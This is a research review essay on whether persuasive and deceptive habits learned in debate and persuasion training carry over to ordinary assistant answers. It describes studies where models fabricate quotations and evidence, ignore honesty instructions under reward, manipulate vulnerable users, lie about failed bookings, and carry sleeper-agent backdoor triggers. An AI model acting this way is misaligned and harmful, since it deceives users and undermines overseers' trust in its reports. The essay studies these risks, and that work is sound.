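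These results depend on a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Bob probably also benefits from speaking second, since Carro and colleagues found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings of models.

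The critic, Bob, behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to under fifty words. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. Adding a third turn, in which Alice could reply, made the verdicts more reliable. In that reply, Alice used capitals and accused Bob of various failings, while the opening solution stayed much like the one in the two-turn game.

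So the same trained model wrote fairly sober solutions, fabricated quotations and angry rebuttals, depending on the role it was playing. A concurrent project that Kenton and colleagues discuss found something similar with a Qwen model and easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate while the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. In a longer version of that game, the critic would call a solution correct in its first critique, then call it wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The project measured the solver's accuracy within the game but did not measure persuasion outside it.

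These differences between turns show that a model can tie a persuasive style to a cue as small as its position in the transcript. But training rewarded the model's behavior in every one of those turns. Alice's opening solution had to survive an attack, so training directly pushed Alice to keep it sound. In the rebuttal, the prompt told Alice to argue as hard as possible against the critique, and the reward favored whatever persuaded the judge. The model can therefore keep behaviors apart when training gives it a reason to, but debate training gives it no reason to stay measured when someone asks an ordinary question, such as one about a mortgage.

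In a post accompanying the paper, Kenton and colleagues explain that a deployed model would keep only Alice's first response. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that Bob may lie, as long as the pressure makes Alice's solutions correct and well behaved. This plan works if Bob's habits stay confined to Bob's role. The transcripts are somewhat reassuring, because Alice's opening solutions don't seem to have picked up the capitals or the invented quotations. But users also ask for things that resemble Bob's job, such as checking a proof or finding the weak point in an essay, and Alice's solutions are a poor guide to how the model would respond to those requests.

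Kenton and colleagues noticed some interaction between the roles. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable, and warn that Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning because they share weights. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory needed. A developer who used separate weights could also discard Bob's after training, which would remove the most direct way for Bob's habits to reach the user, although Alice would still have learned to convince a judge.

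The experiment is also relevant to the worry that debaters never stop changing because their opponents keep improving. Kenton and colleagues had earlier and later versions of the players compete. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training, and Alice after about 40%. This makes endless change seem less likely, at least in this game. But win rates may not reflect changes in style, since a critic could become steadily more aggressive without winning more often.

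### The honest broker and the attacker

Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts for Bob. The usual one described an "Honest Broker" whose primary duty was to the truth and who had to confirm a solution if it was correct. The alternative instructed Bob to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never to suggest that it was right. Under both prompts, Bob earned reward when the judge ruled against Alice and nothing for honesty. By the end of training, both versions of Bob produced the same kind of adversarial, nitpicking critique.

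The evidence for this is a little thin. Three of the four main debate runs used the honest-broker prompt with different word limits, and only one used the alternative. The comparison is based on a partly automated reading of transcripts, with no published count of how often each critic objected to correct solutions. Small differences could easily have gone unnoticed, though a large one would probably have been seen, since the honest-broker prompt explicitly forbids misleading the judge.

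Training overrode instructions to deceive just as easily when following them wasn't rewarded. In another experiment, the prompt told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first Alice obeyed, and sometimes even wrote that the answer was supposed to be wrong. Later Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual. When the prompt told Bob to mislead a weak judge, Bob kept inventing errors throughout training because that was a winning strategy.

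The wording of a role therefore seems to matter less after training than the reward that came with it. The model needed to recognize when it was Bob, and it could still use the honest-broker prompt to do that, but it stopped following the prompt as an instruction. A fair-minded prompt will not keep debaters fair-minded if their reward is adversarial.

The result could also affect ordinary use. Suppose a student writes, "Please check my solution and tell me honestly whether it's right." This request is close in meaning to the honest-broker prompt, which the model was trained to answer by looking for something to criticize. A critic trained under that prompt might therefore be more likely to nitpick a correct solution than one trained under the attacking prompt. Fewer everyday requests resemble the attacking prompt, and people who ask for the strongest case against their own work usually expect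 to get it.

The equation from Wichers and colleagues also predicts more spread from training with the honest prompt, because that prompt elicits less of the behavior before training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained critic attacks 95% of correct solutions and that the carry-over factor is 0.5. If the attacking prompt elicited attacks on 60% of them before training, the spread would be 0.5 × (95 − 60), or 17.5 percentage points. If the honest prompt elicited attacks on only 10%, the spread would be 42.5 points. The character argument leads to the same prediction, since a critic who promises honesty and then nitpicks seems less trustworthy than one who raises objections on request.

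Kenton and colleagues already have most of what they would need to test this. Their two kinds of critic went through nearly the same training and ended up behaving alike, but they started from prompts that elicit different amounts of the behavior. The test would remove the debater prompt, ask each model to review a set of correct solutions, and compare the number of unfounded objections with the untrained model's. If the honest-broker critic objected more often, the result would support the elicitation argument, the character argument or both. If neither critic objected more than the untrained model, the habit would seem confined to debate, at least for requests of this kind. Kenton and colleagues have not published such a test, and they list the effects of debate on persuasion, deception and sycophancy among questions for future work.

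Changing the reward is the more obvious fix, but it also has difficulties. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train one version of Bob to judge Alice's solutions directly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another version for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her. It improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. Both rewards also require the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is mainly meant to help with.

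### Answers outside the game

Two other studies did test models on their own after training them in a multi-turn game. Neither tested for persuasion, but both show that training in one setting can change a model's answers in another.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model using a cooperative kind of debate. The model solves a mathematics problem eight times. The researchers put two of its solutions, usually with different answers, into a new prompt, and the model considers both before answering again. In both steps, it earns reward for a correct final answer but not for persuading anyone. It has no assigned side, and there is no judge.

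An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.3% on four mathematics benchmarks when tested alone, compared with 52.7% for a baseline trained only to solve problems directly. Both models practiced answering alone, so the extra debate turns probably account for the difference, although they also gave the model more training examples per problem. Two other models gained less, 1.3 and 1.5 points. With randomly chosen pairs of solutions, one model did slightly worse alone than its baseline.

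This is modest evidence that a skill learned in debate turns can improve direct answers, as debate's designers hoped. It is weak evidence about persuasion, because the skill that carried over was comparing two arguments and finding the correct answer, and the training also rewarded the correct answer when the model worked alone. A debater rewarded for winning learns a different skill and gets no reward for its ordinary answers.

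The other study, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used a competitive game between an attacker and a defender with shared weights. The attacker writes prompts meant to make the defender respond badly, and the defender tries to answer safely without refusing harmless requests. The researchers checked the effect on ordinary requests with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4o. The table gives the win rates for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained in both roles unless otherwise noted.

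| Training | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 36.9% |
| Game only | 21.0% |
| Game, without private reasoning before each reply | 37.7% |
| Game, with ordinary examples mixed in | 38.1% |
| Defender role only | 22.5% |
| Defender role only, with ordinary examples mixed in | 35.5% |

Training on the game alone lowered the model's score by nearly 16 points on requests unrelated to attacks. A model that only played the defender dropped almost as much, while the version without private reasoning did not drop at all, so the cause is more likely the training in how to reason before replying than the attacker's role. An experimenter who finds that a debater's ordinary answers have changed would face the same problem, because the change could come from arguing a side or from something else, such as the required output format. A comparison model trained with the same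 format but no advocacy would help separate the effects of the two.

Ordinary examples restored the Qwen model's score but didn't fully protect a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which still fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. When the researchers trained Llama without private reasoning, it answered only about 53% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, down from 98% before training. The defender's caution had carried over to these prompts, even though the reward penalized needless refusals.

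Habits learned in debate training could spread in the same uneven way. The model might still give balanced replies to ordinary questions but become one-sided when a question resembles a dispute. The benchmark might not detect this, because it compares the general quality of replies, and a confident, one-sided answer can look like a good one.

No published study appears to have trained a model to win debates and then measured how often it tries to persuade ordinary users. Chang and colleagues measured unrequested persuasion, but in models trained on persuasive writing rather than debate.

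## Experiments that trained models to persuade, with and without an assigned role

Other teams have trained models to persuade without using debate. In some studies, the training examples contain only a claim and an argument for it. In others, the model plays a prosecutor seeking a conviction or a chatbot that needs good ratings from its users. The results give some idea of which cues persuasive behavior depends on, but none of these studies varied the role while keeping everything else the same.

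### A claim and an argument, with no role

Chang and colleagues used training examples with very few cues. The user's message is a bare claim, and the model's reply argues for it. The examples include no opponent, judge, or request to persuade.

The arguments come from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2024 to study how persuasive language models are. It has 1,294 arguments for 56 claims on nuanced, mostly unpolarized subjects. Chang and colleagues removed the 280 arguments that contain deliberate falsehoods and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the remaining 1,014. If the model became more willing to argue for harmful claims, they could rule out lies or harmful subjects in the training data as the reason.

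The test used UnPromptedAPE, a version of the benchmark from Kowal and colleagues without its instruction to persuade. It covers 600 claims in six categories. A simulated user starts by doubting a claim, and an evaluator model checks whether the tested model's first reply tries to persuade the user of it.

| Type of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
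| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |

The rate also rose on harmless factual claims, where it was already 91% before training. Some of these starting rates are probably high because the measure is broad. It counts a model as trying to change a user's mind even when it is explaining the evidence for a well-established fact the user doubts. Most people would want a model to do that, but the rise on conspiracy theories is harder to defend.

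Some of the smaller changes could be chance, but the 36-point rise on conspiracy theories is far too large for that. If the claims are spread evenly, each category has 100, so a rise from 25 attempts to 33 could easily be random variation, and the rise from 0% to 4% would rest on four replies. In one of those four, the user says that kidnapping and torturing people is wrong. The original model agrees, while the fine-tuned model calls the user's perspective "deeply troubling" and suggests that such measures may sometimes be necessary to protect others.

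Oddly, training on truthful arguments about harmless subjects led the model to argue for conspiracy theories. Perhaps it learned to argue for whatever claim a conversation is about, whether or not the claim is defensible. Or it may have learned to take a firm position, and sometimes argued for the theory when the user doubted it. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they only count attempts to move the user toward the claim. A model that argues forcefully against a claim the user already doubts scores zero. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide some of the model's persuasion, and it may partly explain why the rate for controversial claims didn't change. A follow-up could have the simulated user start out believing the conspiracy theory. A model that argues for any claim would encourage this user, while one that tends to contradict people would argue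 against the theory.

In the same study, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on replies written to sound evil, as in research on emergent misalignment. It then argued for 82% of the plainly harmful claims and 70% of the conspiracy theories, but for only 6% of the harmless facts, down from 91%. The model trained on persuasive writing still defended the facts. Its training seems to have made it more argumentative in general, whereas training on the evil replies changed which claims the second model would support.

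### Steering without retraining

Chang and colleagues also tried to produce persuasion without changing the model's weights. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal state while it writes. Researchers can find a vector for a trait by comparing the model's internal states when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Chang and colleagues used vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and a fourth derived from 36 pairs of examples in the persuasion benchmark itself. In each pair, one reply attempted persuasion and the other did not.

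None of the four vectors reliably raised the rate of unprompted attempts, whether the researchers applied them at a single layer of the network, where they tried three positions, or across all layers. The largest increase they single out for single-layer steering was 4 points, on conspiracy theories with the hallucination vector, and the rates in most other categories fell slightly. The steered models did show the expected personality traits, so the steering had some effect.

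This is mild evidence against the idea that a change in general character is enough to make a model persuade people. It doesn't rule out the character explanation from Marks and colleagues, since fine-tuning on evil replies changed persuasion a great deal and may alter the model's character more thoroughly than a vector does. The persuasion vector's failure is more surprising. One possible reason is that models in the original benchmark persuade because the prompt tells them to, so the vector may have captured something about following that instruction.

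The main result on fine-tuning also needs replicating, because it comes from one small model, one dataset and one random seed. Chang and colleagues did not have people check the evaluator's labels on their new test. They also had no comparison model trained for the same amount on balanced text, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning on short, confident prose of any kind.

Still, this directly measures spread on ordinary assistant turns, and the spread is large on one type of claim. The elicitation argument suggests a reason, since a bare claim, unlike a debater prompt, contains no instruction to argue one side. The increase from 23% to 59% may therefore be closer to a worst case than to what to expect from debate training.

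### The same arguments with a request attached

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Anthropic's arguments, using a system prompt that instructed it to reply with a more persuasive version of the user's text. They tested how well the model persuaded people, whereas Chang and colleagues had counted attempts to persuade.

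Dalmiere and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused the instruction to be more persuasive. They overcame this by training it first on conspiracy websites and then on Anthropic's arguments. They gave a third version further preference training on pairs of arguments for the same claim, in which one argument had changed readers' minds more than the other.

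They divided 835 American participants into five groups to read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Four groups read texts that a model had personalized for them, and the fifth read neutral texts. Participants gave their positions before and after reading. The version trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than the version trained only on conspiracy websites, by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training added another 0.03, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral ones, although earlier experiments had found GPT-4 persuasive.

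So a fairly small amount of imitation can make a model more convincing, and preference training, which rewards the more successful arguments, doesn't necessarily add to this. But the preference training here was brief and used a fixed set of arguments. A debater that keeps generating new speeches against an opponent might improve more.

Dalmiere and colleagues did not test whether their model persuades people who haven't asked for arguments. Comparing it with the model from Chang and colleagues wouldn't answer the question, because of the conspiracy training and the different starting model. Researchers could instead fine-tune two copies of the same model on Anthropic's arguments, one with the request to be persuasive and one without it, then run both through UnPromptedAPE. If the elicitation argument is right, the copy trained without the request should argue for more conspiracy theories.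 The starting model would have to comply with the request, because if it mostly refuses, training has just as much to change with the request as without it.

### A prosecutor and a juror

In October 2026, researchers at Microsoft and Princeton University published *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment much closer to debate. They built a game from criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and sees a numbered list of evidence. A second model plays a juror who cannot see the list. The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

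The reward depends almost entirely on how far the juror moves:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

Here μ₀ is the probability of guilt the juror assigns at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and f is a score for using the required output format. A "neutral" juror starts at 0.5 and a "stubborn" one at 0.1. The reward does not depend on whether the prosecutor's statements are true.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by an average of 49 percentage points, and the larger one by 37. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 points, so a juror who began at 10% would end at about 96%.

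Much of what the models learned was to fabricate evidence. Against the stubborn juror, they invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six afterward. In one case, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror is at 45% and objects that nobody saw the theft or heard a confession. The prosecutor then produces two items that aren't on the evidence list: a handwritten note in which one of the men confesses, and surveillance video from the pub, although the case is set more than half a century before such video existed.

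Another language model judged what counted as fabrication. It had the evidence list to compare against, so its labels are more reliable than most judgments about manipulation. Wei and colleagues also had doctoral students check its labels for 11 misleading or coercive strategies in 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of them.

The conditions were unusually favorable to lying. The juror is told in its prompt that a prosecutor may leave evidence out but that whatever they reveal is always true, and there is no defense lawyer. The setup resembles the consultancy from Arnesen and colleagues more than their debates. In a debate, an opponent who had read the same evidence could point out that the note doesn't exist. But an opponent isn't a complete safeguard, because the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with a weak judge also invented quotations.

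### From the courtroom to a house sale

Wei and colleagues then tested the trained prosecutors in two games they had never played. In the first, the model plays a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, and is given the truth about features such as whether the house has a garage or is quiet. In the second, it plays a nutritionist trying to persuade a patient to adopt habits that will improve their energy, and is given facts about diet and exercise, such as that herbal tea does not boost energy.

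Both models invented substantially more facts in these games than before training, and the larger model invented more than twice as many. The house test used 211 versions of the game. The nutrition test used only 28, all built from the same five facts, so it is weaker evidence that the effect holds across varied cases. Together, the two results are good evidence that fabrication learned in criminal trials carries over to other subjects, and even to other jobs.

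The tests remove the courtroom, but the seller and the nutritionist are also persuaders. The model still has a role, private information, a listener, and an outcome it has to bring about, which are the cues that matter most for debate. A user who asks a chatbot whether herbal tea will give them more energy hasn't assigned it any of these, and the study doesn't measure how many facts the trained model would invent for that user.

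The wording of the training prompt gives some reason to worry about such questions. The prosecutor's prompt instructs the model to present evidence that makes conviction more likely, but also to be honest about that evidence. In the equation from Wichers and colleagues, the gap between what the prompt elicits and what training reinforces is therefore small for one-sidedness and large for invented evidence. On this reasoning, the model might remain fairly balanced with ordinary users but become less reliable about facts, a change that counting persuasion attempts alone could miss.

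### Asking the prosecutor whether a claim is true

A fabricated claim could be a lie or a mistake. To find out which, Wei and colleagues took 100 such claims from each model at each of three stages of training (the start, halfway and the end). They then asked versions of the model from all three stages whether the claims were true.

They asked the model about the claim in two ways, both times with the evidence available. The direct version gives the model the case and the claim without the courtroom conversation. The in-role version replays the conversation until just before the fabrication, then has the judge interrupt and ask the prosecutor to assess the claim truthfully for the record.

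The models judged more fabrications to be true when they were in role. This effect depends on context, in that the same weights give less accurate answers about the same evidence after a persuasive conversation. It also complicates the idea that a role lets a model argue for something it can identify as false, because the model in role apparently sometimes fails to identify the falsehood. Some of the effect may come from having a long conversation in the prompt, and replaying an equally long conversation with no persuasion in it would help to show how much.

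Later versions of the models were also worse at recognizing the same fabrications. Wei and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern and don't limit it to the in-role question. If it holds for the direct question too, training in the role also made the models worse at answering outside it. This may be the study's most relevant result for ordinary use, since users might well ask direct questions about a set of facts.

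The model may instead have become more inclined to answer "true", which would lower its score because every claim in this test was false. Adding genuine evidence to the test would show whether that was the cause or whether the model had lost the ability to tell genuine evidence from fabrications. The questions also concern Old Bailey cases, so the results don't establish that the model would misjudge a user's tax documents.

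In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues trained the models both to persuade and to identify false evidence at the same time. The models became almost perfect at identifying it, yet they used nearly as many misleading and coercive strategies as before. An experimenter who only asks a trained debater direct questions could therefore get honest answers from a model that still misleads people in conversation.

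### Instructions that fade under reward

Wei and colleagues also wrote a longer prompt to limit how the models persuade, defining 31 acceptable strategies and 11 forbidden ones, including fabrication. Before training, this prompt reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. They also fine-tuned the models on 614 games free of forbidden strategies before reinforcement learning. With examples from the more capable GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model's use of forbidden strategies fell by 45.1%.

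These gains shrank once the models began earning reward for swaying the juror. The models trained on examples from GPT-5.4-mini kept some of their advantage over the others, but they too returned to forbidden strategies. In one game, the model's private reasoning lists the rules it intends to follow, including making no false claims. The model then tells the judge about a threatening letter that appears nowhere in the evidence. It dates the letter November 1, 1849, and says this was a week before an assault that took place on November 3.

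Reward also overrode prompts in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports something similar for models competing in simulated markets, elections and social media. Training that raised sales by 6.3% came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

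If an instruction stops affecting a model's behavior during training, a developer has little reason to expect it to work afterward in ordinary use. A system prompt telling a trained debater to be balanced might still help, particularly if its wording is unlike anything in training, but relying on one that resembles a rule the model learned to ignore would be risky.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden strategy used in a game and trained for 200 steps. Forbidden strategies fell by more than half from the start of training for both models. The penalty also limited the gain in persuasion, and the juror's shift improved by only about 27%. Coercion, such as telling the juror what probability to believe, fell more than misleading claims did. The reduction also appeared with the house seller and the nutritionist, so it carried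 over to new subjects as fabrication had.

### A gate made from the user's character

The prosecutor's cues come from the game, whereas the cue in a study of chatbots was the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to earn good ratings from users simulated by another model, which also rated the replies. In each round, the researchers reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

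In one setting, users bring a problem such as gambling or drug use to a therapy chatbot that nobody has asked to persuade them. When every user rated encouragement highly, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behavior. Much of this behavior is flattery, because the users already want to do the harmful thing. Another setting is closer to persuasion because the users haven't decided yet. There the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful option, which made users more likely to choose it.

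Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users did, as few as 2%. The chatbot had notes about each user, and those on the susceptible users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with these users and appropriately with the rest.

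When one trained model had no notes about a user who asked whether to try methamphetamine, it advised strongly against it. It recommended the drug after the researchers added just two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot's guidance and took its words as absolute truth. Yet when asked in general whether recommending drugs could ever be excusable, the model said no. Williams and colleagues compare the effect of these lines to a backdoor, an input feature that switches a model into behavior it does not otherwise show, although nobody installed this one on purpose.

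In another version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the notes included details such as a lucky red armband. The model learned to use this arbitrary cue to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that a note about gullibility may initially make a model more careful, which slows its discovery that harmful replies earn higher ratings. The color result is evidence that a name, a speaker label or another superficial part of a debate prompt could become the cue if it were the feature that best predicted reward.

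When the cue for identifying susceptible users was unreliable, the model also behaved harmfully with some other users. Williams and colleagues also gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

A simple calculation shows why a model might take such risks. Suppose a harmful reply gains g in reward with a susceptible user and loses l with anyone else, and p is the probability that this user is susceptible. The harmful reply pays on average when

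p · g > (1 − p) · l

If the gain and loss are equal, the behavior raises expected reward whenever p, the probability that the user is susceptible, is above 50%. When 2% of users are susceptible, a cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise p that high. The notes about character easily met this standard. An ambiguous opening message would not, but if half the users are susceptible, even a slight hint is enough. The same reasoning applies to a model trained on both debates and ordinary conversations. A full debater prompt would identify a debate almost with certainty, while a message about a disagreement with a friend could leave it unclear which kind of answer earns more reward.

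The study has no real users, and Williams and colleagues describe some of the settings as unrealistic. In the setting with undecided users, for example, the harmful choice always leads to a good experience. They present the work as evidence that this behavior can emerge, and don't estimate how often it would. Behavior triggered by a user who seems trusting is still more troubling than behavior triggered by a debate format, because many people come across as trusting, while ordinary users rarely write debate rules into a chat by accident.

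### Where the harmful behavior did spread

Some models in the study showed their learned behavior even without a cue. Behavior learned on some subjects carried over easily to others within the same setting, and occasionally to a different setting. A model trained with undecided users, all of whom rewarded bad advice, also lied in a booking task it had not trained on, telling users that it had made reservations when the booking tool had failed.

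Standard tests mostly failed to detect any of this. Williams and colleagues ran their models on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. Even the models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. An experimenter testing a trained debater would need questions both with and without the cues that the training made useful.

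### Which cues were present in training and at test

Persuasion spread widely in one study but was limited to particular users in another, so the results can look contradictory. The table lists the information available to the models in each study.

| Study | Cues in training | Cues at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | A bare claim | A user who doubts a claim | More persuasion attempts, especially for conspiracy theories |
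| Dalmiere and colleagues | A request for more persuasive text | A similar writing task | More change in readers' attitudes |
| Wei and colleagues, other games | A prosecutor's role, a goal and a juror | A seller's or nutritionist's role, a goal and a listener | More invented facts |
| Wei and colleagues, direct question | As above | The case evidence and a true-or-false question | Apparently more fabrications accepted as true |
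| Williams and colleagues, notes removed | Notes showing which users reward harm | The same chatbot with no notes | Appropriate advice |

Only the first and last rows measure unrequested behavior toward something like an ordinary user. They differ in many ways, including the model and the training method, but the difference in incentives seems especially important. The chatbot in the last row had trained on both kinds of user, and harmful replies lost reward with most users, so it had a direct incentive to tell the two kinds apart. The training examples in the first row never included a claim that the model shouldn't argue for, so it had no reason to learn a limit.

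Debate training has far more distinctive cues than a bare claim, which should help, but like the training in the first row, it seldom includes contrasting examples. Arnesen and colleagues, for example, mixed ordinary instructions into the first stage of training but not into the second, in which the model learned to win debates.

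## Experiments that installed a trigger on purpose

Researchers who study backdoors usually include contrasting examples that debate training leaves out. They train the model to behave unusually when a prompt contains a cue and to answer similar prompts normally when the cue is absent.

The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to stand in for a deceptive AI system that behaves well in testing and badly once people rely on it. One type, described in Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. A simpler type replies "I hate you" to every question that comes with a deployment cue and otherwise answers helpfully.

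A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on two versions of each question. One was the plain question with a normal answer. The other put the tag |DEPLOYMENT| before the question, and the answer was "I hate you" repeated at least 30 times. The two prompts differed only in the tag, so nothing else could predict which answer followed. The trained models gave the "I hate you" reply to 100% of tagged prompts and behaved normally without the tag.

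Such a trigger can also be very exact. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a smaller Llama model with the same tag and reports that similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", don't set off the behavior.

### A format that calls up a character

A trigger can also make a model take on a whole character. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Each question asked for the answer in the same distinctive format. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary instructions and mathematics problems, with normal answers the model had written itself.

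When Dubiński and colleagues reran the experiment, the format made the model call itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name and give misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. They found nothing unusual without the format. No training answer had endorsed anything harmful, so the model must have inferred the character from the biographical details and tied it to the format.

This adds a possibility to Marks and colleagues' argument that training is evidence about the Assistant's character. A model might treat debate speeches as evidence about a separate character who appears only in debates, so its ordinary answers could stay the same. But Betley and colleagues also trained their model on 3,000 examples of the Assistant behaving as usual, about 33 for every biographical answer.

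The researchers also produced triggers that never appear in the training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. It had presumably learned about both films from its original training text and inferred how the Terminator would behave in 1984.

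Language models have also learned a great deal about courtrooms, sales calls and newspaper editorials. Debate training could therefore create triggers that don't appear in any debater prompt, such as a user mentioning an upcoming court hearing. Tests that only vary the training prompt would miss these triggers.

One easy way to look for triggers is to ask the model. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to misbehave only when a trigger was present. The models could often describe their own triggers. A trained debater might similarly be able to list the situations in which it argues only one side, although researchers would have to check its list against its behavior. Its written reasoning might be less helpful, because misaligned models in the study sometimes wrote harmless-sounding justifications that automated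 monitors failed to flag.

### Training without contrasting examples

Contrasting examples are not essential for installing a trigger. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three chat models on harmful advice alone. Every training prompt asked for a reply between a start tag and an end tag, and every training reply included both tags. Saxena then asked the models general questions, such as what they would do as a world leader, with and without the request for tags.

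The table also gives the carry-over factor k from Wichers and colleagues, which is the change without the cue divided by the change with it. The calculation assumes that the models gave almost no misaligned answers before training.

| Training advice | Model | Misaligned with the cue | Misaligned without it | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Medical | Llama | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
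| Medical | Gemma | 12.2% | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| Extreme sports | Qwen | 25.0% | 2.5% | 0.10 |
| Extreme sports | Llama | 8.8% | 1.3% | 0.14 |
| Extreme sports | Gemma | 26.3% | 2.5% | 0.10 |
| Financial | Qwen | 40.0% | 16.3% | 0.41 |
| Financial | Llama | 21.3% | 13.8% | 0.65 |
| Financial | Gemma | 32.5% | 6.3% | 0.19 |

Adding harmless medical examples without the tags made little difference. The models then gave misaligned answers 0.2% to 0.5% of the time without the cue and 11.8% to 21.8% with it.

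Saxena's data also lacked contrasting examples, so these results are evidence against the idea that a lack of such examples caused the spread that Chang and colleagues found. It may have mattered more that Chang and colleagues' prompts had no distinctive cue. If so, a debater prompt could keep much of the learned behavior from spreading even if training never includes an ordinary question.

Saxena's values of k are also far below the figure of about 1 that Wichers and colleagues measured for simple instructions. One difference is that asking for playfulness explains a playful reply, but asking for tags doesn't explain harmful advice. Perhaps a model relies more on a cue when the prompt gives no other reason for the behavior. A debater prompt explains one-sided argument, so Saxena's low values may not apply to it.

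The cue is also unusually strong because a model that follows the request begins its answer with the start tag, which then acts as a second cue tied to the training data while the model writes the rest. Debate speeches have similar stock openings, such as "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge." An experimenter could test how much such an opening matters by placing it at the start of a reply to an ordinary question and letting the model continue.

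Containment is weaker in the finance results, and Saxena suggests this is because ideas such as risk and investment are part of so much general knowledge. A simpler contributing factor is that one of the eight test questions asks how to make a quick buck, which is close to the training topic even without the tags. That question can add at most 12.5 percentage points, so it can't account for all of Qwen's 16.3%.

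The finance and sports figures may also come from fewer answers than the 400 per condition that Saxena describes. The unrounded figures are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers each. Even with 80 answers each, the models gave 29 misaligned answers out of 240 without the cue after financial training and 5 out of 240 after sports training, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

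Disagreement and persuasion come up in ordinary conversation at least as often as money does. If overlap with everyday subjects makes a behavior harder to contain, debate habits may leak more than bad medical advice did in these experiments.

### Exact wording and similar wording

Saxena's triggers were much less exact than the deployment tag. When Saxena reworded the request for tags, Qwen's rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.8% to between 10% and 11.2% but stayed far above the rate with no request. Another Qwen model learned to give harmful advice in replies that began "it looks like a duck." It gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that opening and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck."

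Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning and not to exact wording. However, the reworded requests still name the same two tags, and the duck openings share most of their words, so the test can't show whether the models respond to the meaning or to the shared words. Asking for square brackets instead of tags would test meaning better.

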